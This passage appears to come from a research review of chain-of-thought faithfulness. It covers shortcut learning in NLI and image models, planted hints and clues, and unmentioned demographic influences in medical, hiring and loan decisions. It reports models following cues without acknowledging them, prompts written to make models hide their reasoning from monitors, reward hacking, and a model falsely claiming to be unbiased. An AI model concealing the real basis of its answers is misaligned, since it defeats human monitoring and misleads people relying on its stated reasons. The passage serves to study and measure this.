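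Wei and colleagues average over the tokens in each step, which removes the effect of length but can hide a decisive word. In a step of 100 tokens, the doubled probability of "but" adds only 0.007 to the average.

Scoring a fixed response also leaves out the other ways the model could have reached B. Without the hint, the model might write this argument half as often but a different argument for B more often, leaving the rate of B unchanged. The score for the text would then be positive even though the hint's total effect on the answer was zero. Detecting this requires the kind of resampling that Macar and colleagues used. Wei and colleagues avoid it because it takes much more compute.

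## Shortcuts and tasks in which the reliance is built in

Researchers come closest to knowing what an answer depended on when they build the reliance in, either by training a model on data that reward it for using a cue or by asking questions it can't answer without the cue. Bastings and colleagues could grade attribution methods because they had planted the shortcuts themselves.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

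A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In their simplest example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and each rule would have worked on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned position.

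Tests for shortcuts in language follow the same logic, but the results are harder to interpret. In *natural language inference*, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences for the standard datasets, and their wording habits made some labels predictable without the first sentence. They often wrote a contradiction by adding a word such as "nobody". For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. It labeled 67 percent of the pairs in one large dataset correctly, compared with 34 percent for always giving the most common label. The best model that read both sentences correctly labeled 93 percent of the pairs the simple classifier had got right and 73 percent of the rest. Gururangan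 and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on these wording habits.

The gap doesn't prove that, because the pairs the simple classifier got wrong may be harder. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, kept the second sentence and rewrote the first so that the correct label changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a sentence that puts her in a green field, but follows from one that puts her on an ox in the Sahara. A model that ignored the first sentence would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero. Their model averaged 73 percent on pairs from the same dataset, so it mostly used the first sentence, although it could have ignored it. It scored only 42 percent when the edit turned a neutral pair into one where the second sentence follows from the first.

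A later paper, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models do rely on one sentence, depending on the task and the data. Testing one sentence alone can miss shortcuts that involve both. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised a classifier's accuracy from 70.1 to 74.6 percent.

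*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a cleaner test called HANS, which targets the rule that a second sentence follows from the first if all its words appear in the first. The rule gives the right answer when "The judge was paid by the actor" is followed by "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when it is followed by "The judge paid the actor". In the training data, 2,158 pairs supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it.

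All four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on these data did well on the usual test set. BERT, the best of them, scored 84 percent. On HANS, they were almost always right when the rule gave the correct label, but when it gave the wrong one, their accuracy was below 10 percent in most cases. Random guessing would have scored 50 percent.

Crowd workers also found HANS harder than the usual test, but their accuracy was about the same whether the rule gave the correct label (75 percent) or not (77 percent), so harder sentences can't explain the models' results. The models' errors went almost entirely in the direction the rule predicts, and adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data fixed most of these errors. BERT didn't apply the rule uniformly. It correctly rejected 39 percent of inferences like the one from "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" to "The actor saw the doctor",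 but none of those that swapped subject and object.

A well-known case involving images is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing the questioner's face. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports similar behavior in an image classifier that was good at recognizing horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in the corner. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's prediction of a horse, and pasting one onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse.

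This classifier makes no random draws, so cutting the tag out of one photograph is a sound but-for test for that photograph. The same test on a language model compares two separate random runs.

### Shortcuts in current language models

Language models can often pick the right option in a multiple-choice test without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three exam datasets. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on grade-school science.

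Researchers usually attribute such results to flaws in the options, but a capable model can also infer the missing question from them. Given only water vapor, carbon dioxide, ozone and methane, it might well guess that the question concerns greenhouse gases. When models guessed the missing science question in their chains of thought, the guess matched the original in meaning 83 percent of the time if they chose the correct answer and 9 percent of the time if they chose a wrong one. Doing well without the question therefore doesn't prove that a model used a shallow shortcut.

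This evidence comes from chains of thought, which may leave things out. Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence, though they checked that the chains of thought mentioned cues they had deliberately added, such as duplicate options. They also confirmed one shortcut by changing the options. Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, but not the question, which was about demonstrating an exothermic reaction. The model correctly picked the engine because that was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out.

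Even a known shortcut can be hard to correct for. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to edit each input so that the shortcut's value changes, then takes a weighted average of the original model's predictions. The paper proves that some set of weights gives the best possible predictor that ignores the shortcut. But those weights depend on the training data, and researchers generally can't work them out from the trained model and unlabeled examples. A practical version, which selects among several weightings, still performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on balanced data.

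Shortcuts can also affect how much a model writes down. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic arithmetic problems in which certain values of one number directly indicated the solution. The models skipped steps more often when the number had one of those values.

### Having a habit and acting on it

The horse classifier tended to use source tags, but about four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped maps of the pixels that had influenced its classifications and found that it also used other strategies, such as detecting a horse and rider or the wooden hurdles used in show jumping. If a photograph contains both a tag and a rider, knowing that the classifier often uses tags isn't enough to determine what it used for that photograph.

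A simple model shows how far apart the disposition and the single occasion can be. Suppose a task has two labels. A shortcut decides a share u of the answers, and a sounder method, which is right with probability q, decides the rest. Then

accuracy when the shortcut gives the right label = u + (1 − u)q

accuracy when the shortcut gives the wrong label = (1 − u)q

The difference between the two accuracies is u, provided the model uses the shortcut equally often in both groups and the sounder method works equally well in both. If the accuracies are 93 and 63 percent, then u is 0.3 and q is 0.9. Here is how 100 examples divide when the shortcut gives the right label.

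| | Sounder method would be right | Sounder method would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut decides | 27 | 3 |
| Sounder method decides | 63 | 7 |

The model gets 93 of these examples right. The shortcut decided 30 of those answers, but only 3 would have been different without it, because the sounder method would have given the same answer in the other 27. The test shows that the model tends to use the shortcut, but it doesn't identify any of the 30 examples.

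The stronger a model's disposition to use a cue, the safer it is to attribute a single answer to that cue. On most parts of HANS, the models' accuracy was around 90 points or more higher when word overlap pointed to the right answer than when it pointed to the wrong one, so someone who attributed any one answer to word overlap would seldom be wrong. The attribution is less certain for ordinary sentence pairs, where other features compete with word overlap and the models may use it less.

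### Training a model to follow a cue

Researchers who train a model on data with a planted shortcut can't assume that the model will learn it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five correlations in sound recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. Stronger correlations are easier to learn, according to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026).

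Reinforcement learning can make a model rely almost totally on a cue. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used seven cues that always pointed to wrong answers, including a professor's opinion, metadata and black squares. They trained Llama 3.1 8B by rewarding it for giving the cued answer when there was a cue and the correct answer when there wasn't. By the end of training, it followed the cues at least 99 percent of the time.

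To get the model to admit this, Turpin and colleagues applied *verbalization fine-tuning* before the reinforcement learning. They collected cases where a cue had changed the model's answer without the model acknowledging it. For each case, they had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the chain of thought the model had written when the cue was absent, so that it reached the cued answer and gave the cue as the reason. They then fine-tuned the model on these edited texts, using only two of the seven cues. Through consistency training, a second version of the model instead learned to reason as if the cue were absent. The table gives results after reinforcement learning for the five cues that neither method had used.

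| Preparation | Acknowledges the cue when influenced | Follows the cue without acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 94% | 6% |

The second column is a share of all responses, including those the cue did not influence. Consistency training at first cut cue-following on these five cues from 10 to 2.5 percent. Once the reward favored following cues, the model learned to follow them despite that training and almost never acknowledged them.

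This training is strong evidence, but not proof, that a given response relied on the cue. After training, the unprepared model answered about 65 percent of questions correctly without a cue, so a particular wrong option would attract roughly 12 percent of answers. With a cued rate of 99 percent, the excess fraction R is (0.99 − 0.12)/0.99, or about 0.88. At least 88 percent of the cued answers therefore depended on the cue in the but-for sense. That is an average over questions, and R would be much lower on a question where the cue pointed to the wrong answer the model gives most often without a cue.

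On such a question, the model would probably still have used the cue. To detect this, Turpin and colleagues moved the cue to a second wrong answer and checked whether the model followed it. In the greenhouse example, a model that ignored the professor would match both hints, B and then D, in only 0.30 × 0.20 = 6 percent of pairs. Removing the hint would give false alarms in 21 percent. Moving the cue is the better test, but it still compares two runs and doesn't show how the model produced its answer in either one.

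The training doesn't show this either, because the reward depended only on the final answer. The model may have learned something broader than the experimenters intended. When Turpin and colleagues left three cues out of the reinforcement learning, the models still came to follow those cues about 70 percent of the time. Models can also differ in what they learn. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, after fine-tuning, a tendency to cheat on coding problems spread to new problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models.

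A model can also learn to acknowledge cues whether or not they influenced its answer. Right after verbalization fine-tuning, the model correctly claimed no influence in 97 percent of the cases where an unfamiliar cue hadn't affected its answer. Balanced accuracy, which also counts missed acknowledgements, was 68 percent. It rose to 77 percent during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57 percent as the model began to acknowledge cues almost every time. By the end, cues influenced nearly every answer, so nearly every acknowledgement was true. But an acknowledgement that always appears doesn't help a reader tell whether a cue influenced a particular response.

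The model sometimes reported influences when there was no cue. In one case it wrote "I'm biased toward one of the first options" and answered A. Turpin and colleagues can't say whether it had invented this or noticed a real effect of the options' order.

### Questions that only the clue can answer

If a model can't reach the target answer without the cue, the base rate is zero and R is 1. Every target answer then counts as caused by the cue, and the upper and lower bounds on a judge's recall meet. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) comes close to this ideal. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B as follows:

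1. Choose difficult math problems with whole-number answers, and keep those that the model gets wrong in all ten attempts.
2. Add a clue to the prompt that encodes the answer.
3. If the model now answers correctly, label the run as having used the clue.
4. Have a judge check whether the chain of thought reveals this.

Multiple-choice questions would not have worked, because a model can change a wrong answer to the right one without a clue. When METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without clues, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time.

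The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles. One was a fake software report containing the line "(val * 7 - 12) == 37", which is true when val is 7. Another was an email about a brainteaser whose solution, plus 4, was the target answer. METR measured how hard each clue was by asking the model to decode it without a chain of thought. If the model succeeded at most 1 percent of the time, METR classed the clue as requiring written reasoning.

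For clues in that class, METR examined 21,272 runs and found three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. A model passed if its text either referred to the clue or showed every major step of decoding it. In METR's example, a model that writes that it saw the numbers in a dream still passes if it then does the arithmetic. Under a stricter standard that required an explicit reference to the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

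METR doubts some of its own labels. For clues that the model could decode immediately at most 70 percent of the time, its staff reviewed every text that the looser judge had failed. They rejected about 80 percent of the judge's verdicts, which left nine failures. In two of the nine, the model seemed to have solved the math problem properly. Ten failed attempts at a problem can't rule out that the model sometimes solves it. If the remaining problems had an average solution rate of one in a thousand, about 21 of the 21,272 runs would have been correct without the clue, which is seven times the number of suspected omissions.

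In one case that is harder to explain away, the clue was the length of a Latin phrase plus 59. The model worked briefly on the math problem, broke off and gave the correct answer, 113, without mentioning the clue. It had never managed to decode this kind of clue in a single step. METR points out that a long chain of thought gives a model many more chances to do so, because the network makes a full pass for every token, whatever the token is. If each pass had an independent 1 percent chance of success, a model would almost certainly decode the clue at some point in 1,000 tokens, without writing anything about it.

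The 21,272 runs are also less evidence than they seem. METR combined each clue with about 100 math problems, six prompts and three models, but on average only about 55 clues required written reasoning, and many of those were built from the same templates.

### Why models omit simple hints but not complex clues

METR's result and the low disclosure rates for simple hints can both be true. A model can take in "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is B" in a single pass, without writing about it. Decoding a complex clue usually takes several steps that depend on one another, and some of them have to appear in the text. Turpin and colleagues make a similar point about their cues, which were simple enough for models to exploit without a chain of thought.

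Whether a model discloses a cue depends on whether using the cue takes written reasoning, not on whether answering the question does. Anthropic found that models disclosed hints less often on harder questions, but the hints were just as simple. In the thyroid task used by Bürger and colleagues, the diagnosis needed written reasoning, but almost none of the texts gave as a reason the patient's sex, which needs no decoding.

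The two results also use different standards. A model that shows its arithmetic but attributes the numbers to a dream would pass METR's looser test but fail one that requires it to acknowledge the clue. The arithmetic may be enough for someone trying to catch misbehavior. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the math problem and the model's output, but not the clue, and o3 detected 99.3 percent of the runs that had used a clue. It wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the runs that hadn't. Even when the clue was trivial to decode, o3 caught about 99 percent of the runs that used it. An answer without supporting work is suspicious when the problem is hard, but much less so on a multiple-choice question with a plausible argument for the chosen option.

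The comparison may make the detector look more accurate than it is. METR could not confirm that a run with a clue had ignored it, so the runs without clue use came from easier problems and different prompts. The detector could have been responding partly to those differences.

### The price of certainty

METR had to push the models to use the clues, because with an ordinary prompt Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85 percent of the time. The main prompt called the math problem "unsolvable" and the clue "solvable", and told the model to solve what it could. METR then kept only clues that the Claude models used at least 95 percent of the time, with a lower threshold for Qwen. These steps make the labels more reliable, but they make using the clue the assigned task. A model that writes out its work on an assigned task may be less open about a hint it isn't supposed to use.

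METR tested this partly by hiring specialists, who spent 119 hours writing prompts designed to make the models hide their reasoning. The prompts lowered the disclosure rate for easy clues but not for hard ones. METR acknowledges that prompting may not bring out everything a model can do, so the result doesn't show that the models couldn't hide their use of hard clues.

Natural cues are usually weaker than planted ones. In the greenhouse example, the model already answers B 30 percent of the time, and the professor's hint makes that answer more likely. With clues like METR's, the model never gets the answer without the clue, so the clue has to supply all of it. The model then also has no ready argument to offer in place of the clue. In the greenhouse example, it can argue reasonably well for carbon dioxide whether or not it followed the professor.

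Training can strengthen a cue's influence so much that the model routinely reports the cue, as happened late in Turpin and colleagues' experiment. They suspect that a more realistic training mixture, in which following the cue helps only some of the time, would avoid this. Such a mixture would be a fairer test of whether the model's acknowledgements match the cue's actual influence, but the experimenters would be less sure which answers the cue had influenced.

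## Unmentioned influences in realistic tasks

In ordinary use, the cues that influence an answer are usually part of the task. A medical record gives the patient's sex because it may bear on the diagnosis, and a resume normally includes the applicant's name. It is harder to show that a model relied on such a cue without mentioning it than to show this for a planted hint, because the effects are smaller and the right answer may depend on the cue.

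### Facts in a patient's record

Bürger and colleagues used three classification tasks that are hard to do without written reasoning:

- Thyroid disease: choose among 10 diagnoses, given 22 facts about a real patient.
- General diagnosis: choose among 48 conditions, given a synthetic patient's age, sex and answers to interview questions.
- Olympic sport: choose among 14 sports, given eight facts about an athlete, such as height, weight and host city.

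The researchers deleted one fact at a time and sampled 1,000 chains of thought per condition to measure how each deletion changed the rate of correct answers. Their main result includes only cases where the model, when forced to answer immediately, was correct less than 1 percent of the time. In those cases, the model can't have had its answer ready before it started writing.

For Qwen3-8B on the thyroid task, the excess fractions imply that the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of correct diagnoses and that a note about a thyroxine query influenced at least 24 percent. The model almost never gave either fact as a reason in its chains of thought. On the general diagnosis task, it also cited age and sex as reasons much less often than their effects imply it used them. Strict judging doesn't explain this gap, because in doubtful cases the labeling rules counted a fact as used.

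The percentages are averages over only the cases where deleting the fact lowered the rate of correct answers by more than 8 points. Of roughly 50 patients with compensated hypothyroidism, for example, 13 met that threshold when their sex was deleted and 14 when the thyroxine note was deleted.

In one published case, a 61-year-old man has a total T4 (a thyroid hormone level) of 114. Given his full record, the model calls this level normal and reaches the correct diagnosis. When his sex is omitted, it calls the same level "a bit low" and gets the diagnosis wrong. The difference could be chance, because each result comes from a single run and the model makes the same mistake when his age is omitted. But the case shows how a fact could influence a diagnosis by changing how the model describes another fact.

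Bürger and colleagues suggest three explanations for the omissions. The fact may slightly bias the reasoning throughout, the model may apply it implicitly (for instance by using the normal range for men), or the model may reason about it internally without writing that reasoning down. The third would be the most worrying for anyone monitoring a model, but the experiment can't distinguish between the three.

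### Is a systematic influence a key one?

These omissions count as failures only if a systematic influence is a key factor, as Bürger and colleagues assume. They concede that a fact could instead have its effect by repeatedly deciding close cases.

Suppose the patient's sex raises the rate of correct diagnoses from 40.5 to 50 percent, which gives an excess fraction of 19 percent. Sex might be decisive in about a fifth of the correct runs and play no part in the rest. But the same two rates could also arise in a chain of thought with 25 small decisions, where the majority determines the answer, if sex raised the chance that each decision favored the correct diagnosis from 47.6 to 50 percent. No single step would then depend on sex enough for it to be mentioned.

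The 8-point threshold doesn't exclude this possibility, and close calls meet it more easily. The rise from 40.5 to 50 percent is a shift of about 0.39 in log-odds. If the model already diagnosed a patient correctly 86 percent of the time, the same shift would raise the rate only to 90 percent, too little to qualify.

In the frozen-text test, adding either fact late had little effect. That result is also consistent with a small bias spread over many steps, which weakens the case that each text left out a key factor. A hospital would still want to know that a patient's sex changes nearly one in five correct diagnoses for some patients, so the model's documentation should include this, whether or not each chain of thought should have mentioned it.

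### When removing a fact changes the right answer

Unlike deleting a professor's hint, which leaves the correct answer unchanged, deleting a symptom can change which diagnosis the evidence supports. In one of the general diagnosis cases, a patient with acid reflux reports a burning sensation that rises from the stomach to the throat. A good doctor would be less certain without that sentence. If the model becomes less accurate without it, this is evidence that the model used the symptom, but not that it gave the symptom too much weight. The experiment also tracks only the correct diagnosis, so it doesn't score facts that lead the model to a wrong one.

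The experiment also underestimates a deleted fact's influence if the model can infer that fact from what remains. A thyroid record with the patient's sex deleted still shows whether the patient is pregnant, and some of the general interviews include a question about the patient's first menstrual period. The laboratory values overlap even more. In both printed thyroid records, the free thyroxine index equals total T4 divided by T4 uptake (114/0.84 is about 136), so anyone who knows the formula can calculate any one of the three from the other two. Deleting related facts together would help, but someone would have to decide which facts are related.

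The thyroxine note has the opposite problem, because deleting it removes little medical information. In the printed records, the deleted sentence says that the patient does *not* have a query about thyroxine use, and the sentence before it already says that the patient isn't taking thyroxine. Some of the effect may therefore come from the wording, as with the paraphrases that Yang and colleagues tested. A consistent effect across 14 patients is unlikely to be a fluke of one prompt, but it could still be a response to an extra sentence about thyroxine. Replacing the sentence with an irrelevant one of the same length would be a useful control.

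Two realistic tasks from Guan and colleagues add information instead. Health Queries adds a section of evidence or the patient's self-diagnosis to a medical question, and Memory puts demographic details in stored notes about the user. A model should weigh these cues differently. New evidence should often change the answer, while a self-diagnosis is partly evidence and partly opinion. A user's age may be essential to a question about medication and irrelevant to one about grammar. An average disclosure rate would therefore count omissions of good and bad reasons together.

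### The same answer to opposite questions

Researchers can also find signs of an unmentioned influence without adding or deleting anything. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one film came out later than another and the reverse. They sampled 10 responses to each question and flagged a pair if it met three conditions:

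- At least 15 of the 20 responses gave the same answer, yes or no.
- Across similar questions, the model's answers deviated from an even split by at least 5 percent.
- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that tendency.

The share of flagged pairs was 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. In one example, the question was whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When the question was whether the salt flat was south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 runs. The reason given in the printed response was that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

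The contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not what the model relied on. The model may have been biased toward "no" and found an argument to fit, or the wording may have changed which facts it recalled. In the second case, each chain of thought could be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues favor the first explanation, partly because probes could detect some of this bias before the reasoning began, though they call this evidence preliminary.

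Chance also accounts for some of the flagged pairs. A model that answers yes 65 percent of the time to both questions would meet the first condition in about a quarter of samples. When the researchers took 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76 percent of the flagged pairs still qualified.

### Names and colleges on resumes

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job candidates whose resumes differed only in signs of race or gender. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, interview rates were almost equal across groups. When the prompts added details about the company or told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female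 candidates.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the justifications that three commercial models gave. Claude Sonnet 4, which had been trained to reason, had gaps of 10 to 11 points in one scenario. Its decision changed with the demographic signal on 63 resumes, and none of its chains of thought acknowledged the signal. Some of the 63 changes may have been chance, but any that the signal caused went unacknowledged.

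A second experiment removed the names and added membership of a college alumni network. Open models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can also signal prestige or region, so Karvonen and Marks tested whether race was responsible. Using separate synthetic data, they found a direction u in the network's activations that distinguishes Black from White candidates. They then changed each activation v to

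v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. This reduced the gap to below about 2.5 points in most cases. It is good evidence that the college stood in for race, although the direction might also carry other associations.

### Searching for influences nobody specified

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice in four steps:

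1. A language model reads 30 sample inputs and proposes attributes that might affect decisions.
2. Another model writes two versions of each input, one that strengthens the attribute and one that weakens or removes it.
3. A statistical test checks whether the decision flips more often in one direction than in the other.
4. A judge discards the attribute if the texts cite it as a reason in more than 30 percent of the flipped pairs.

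Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), the search found 52 unmentioned biases, with an average effect of 3.4 points. Most involved gender, race or ethnicity, but some models also favored formal writing, English proficiency or knowledge of Spanish. "Bias" here means any systematic effect, even one that might be legitimate. In one loan application, a janitor claimed an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 treated this as possible fraud when the applicant was Caucasian and as a strong income when he was African American.

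A search like this can produce false positives. If 100 attributes had no effect, testing each at the usual 5 percent significance level would still flag about five. The researchers therefore divided the 5 percent threshold by the number of attributes tested for each combination of model and task. With 21 combinations, only about one should contain a false positive, so most of the 52 effects are probably real.

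The sizes of these biases are less certain. With typical sample sizes, the test could reliably detect only effects of at least 4 to 5 points, more than the average effect it found. Smaller effects pass mainly when luck inflates the estimate, so the sizes of the biases that passed are more likely to be too high. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because the strict test misses borderline biases, but that makes only the number of biases a lower bound.

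Chance flips also affect the disclosure rates. If b pairs flip one way and c the other, the test compares b − c with √(b + c). For Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, the published effect sizes and p-values imply roughly these counts:

| | Religion | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Flips in favor of the minority | 224 | 120 |
| Flips in favor of the majority | 131 | 30 |
| Flipped pairs that cite the attribute | 12.4% | 1.7% |
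| Same, if chance flips cancel and cite nothing | 48% | 3% |

Chance flips should go both ways about equally often, so up to 262 of the 355 flips for religion could be chance. There is no reason to expect a text to cite religion if religion made no difference. On the assumption most favorable to the model, it cited religion in about half of the remaining pairs, and the bias would no longer count as unmentioned. The ethnicity bias would still count as unmentioned by a wide margin after the same correction.

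The edits can also change more than the intended attribute. A quality check removed 42 percent of the proposed attributes, but some problems remain. In the printed example for Spanish, the edited resume also gains experience in translating documents. The model also cites bilingualism in the candidate's favor, so this pair isn't an example of an omission.

As a further check, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to have certain biases. The search found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly discarded all 40 that it was told to state. This test shows that the method can find strong influences, but it doesn't measure how often the method would report them in a model that has none.

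Some influences aren't in the prompt, so no edit to the input would remove them. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) report in *Value Leakage* that models' values, including a preference for the company that developed them, affect the information they give. On an estimation task, Claude models falsely claimed in their chains of thought to be unbiased, while Qwen models explained how their values biased their answers.

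### Remarks made in passing

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, by Duzan and Stickland, compares two ways of delivering the same cue to seven reasoning models. The prompt either included the cue incidentally, such as in a passing remark about an airline's labor practices, or instructed the model to act on the cue and conceal it. A judge that was told which cue to look for then read the chains of thought in cases where the cue had apparently changed the model's behavior.

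| Task | Detected, incidental cue | Detected, instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice between two options | 16% | 62% |
| Rating essays, poems, job candidates or patients | 57% | 68% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions, with a pattern in the positions of earlier answers | 5% (75% for Grok 3 Mini) | 60% |
| Choosing a software library | 93% | 94% |

The 5 percent is the average for the other six models. Models apparently have difficulty following an instruction without writing about it, so tests that use instructions can make monitoring look more reliable than it would be with incidental cues. The coding task shows that models don't always omit incidental cues.

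When a system prompt told models to base their analysis on core practical factors such as price and convenience, detection on the everyday choices fell from 16 to 5 percent, but the models switched almost as often as before. A developer who adds such a prompt to reduce bias may mainly be making the bias harder to detect.

Duzan and Stickland also split some remarks into chains of facts that a model had to connect before it could use them. On the everyday choices, detection rose from 12 to 51 percent. This agrees in direction with METR's result for complex clues, though METR found near-total disclosure. Stronger models needed chains of 15 links instead of 6 before they had to write out the connections.

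### Natural cues and planted hints

In both kinds of experiment, models often fail to mention cues that are easy to use, and they can argue for different answers from the same facts. In Bürger and colleagues' medical cases, the omissions can't be explained by the model already having an answer before it starts reasoning. The same is partly true of their planted hints, since two of their four models sometimes gave the hinted answer only after a chain of thought.

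The evidence about single responses is much weaker for natural cues. The excess fraction was about 88 percent for the model that Turpin and colleagues trained to follow hints, but only 19 percent for the patient's sex, so a particular correct diagnosis may well not have depended on the patient's sex. A mention of the cue is also less informative, because models often restate the whole patient record before they start to reason.

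Planted hints also make the judge's job easier, because the experimenter can tell the judge which cue to look for. A doctor who reads a model's reasoning doesn't know which detail to suspect. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) puts its judge closer to the doctor's position by withholding both the planted misinformation and the correct answer. The judge scores from 0 to 100 how likely it is that something other than the clinical evidence influenced the decision.
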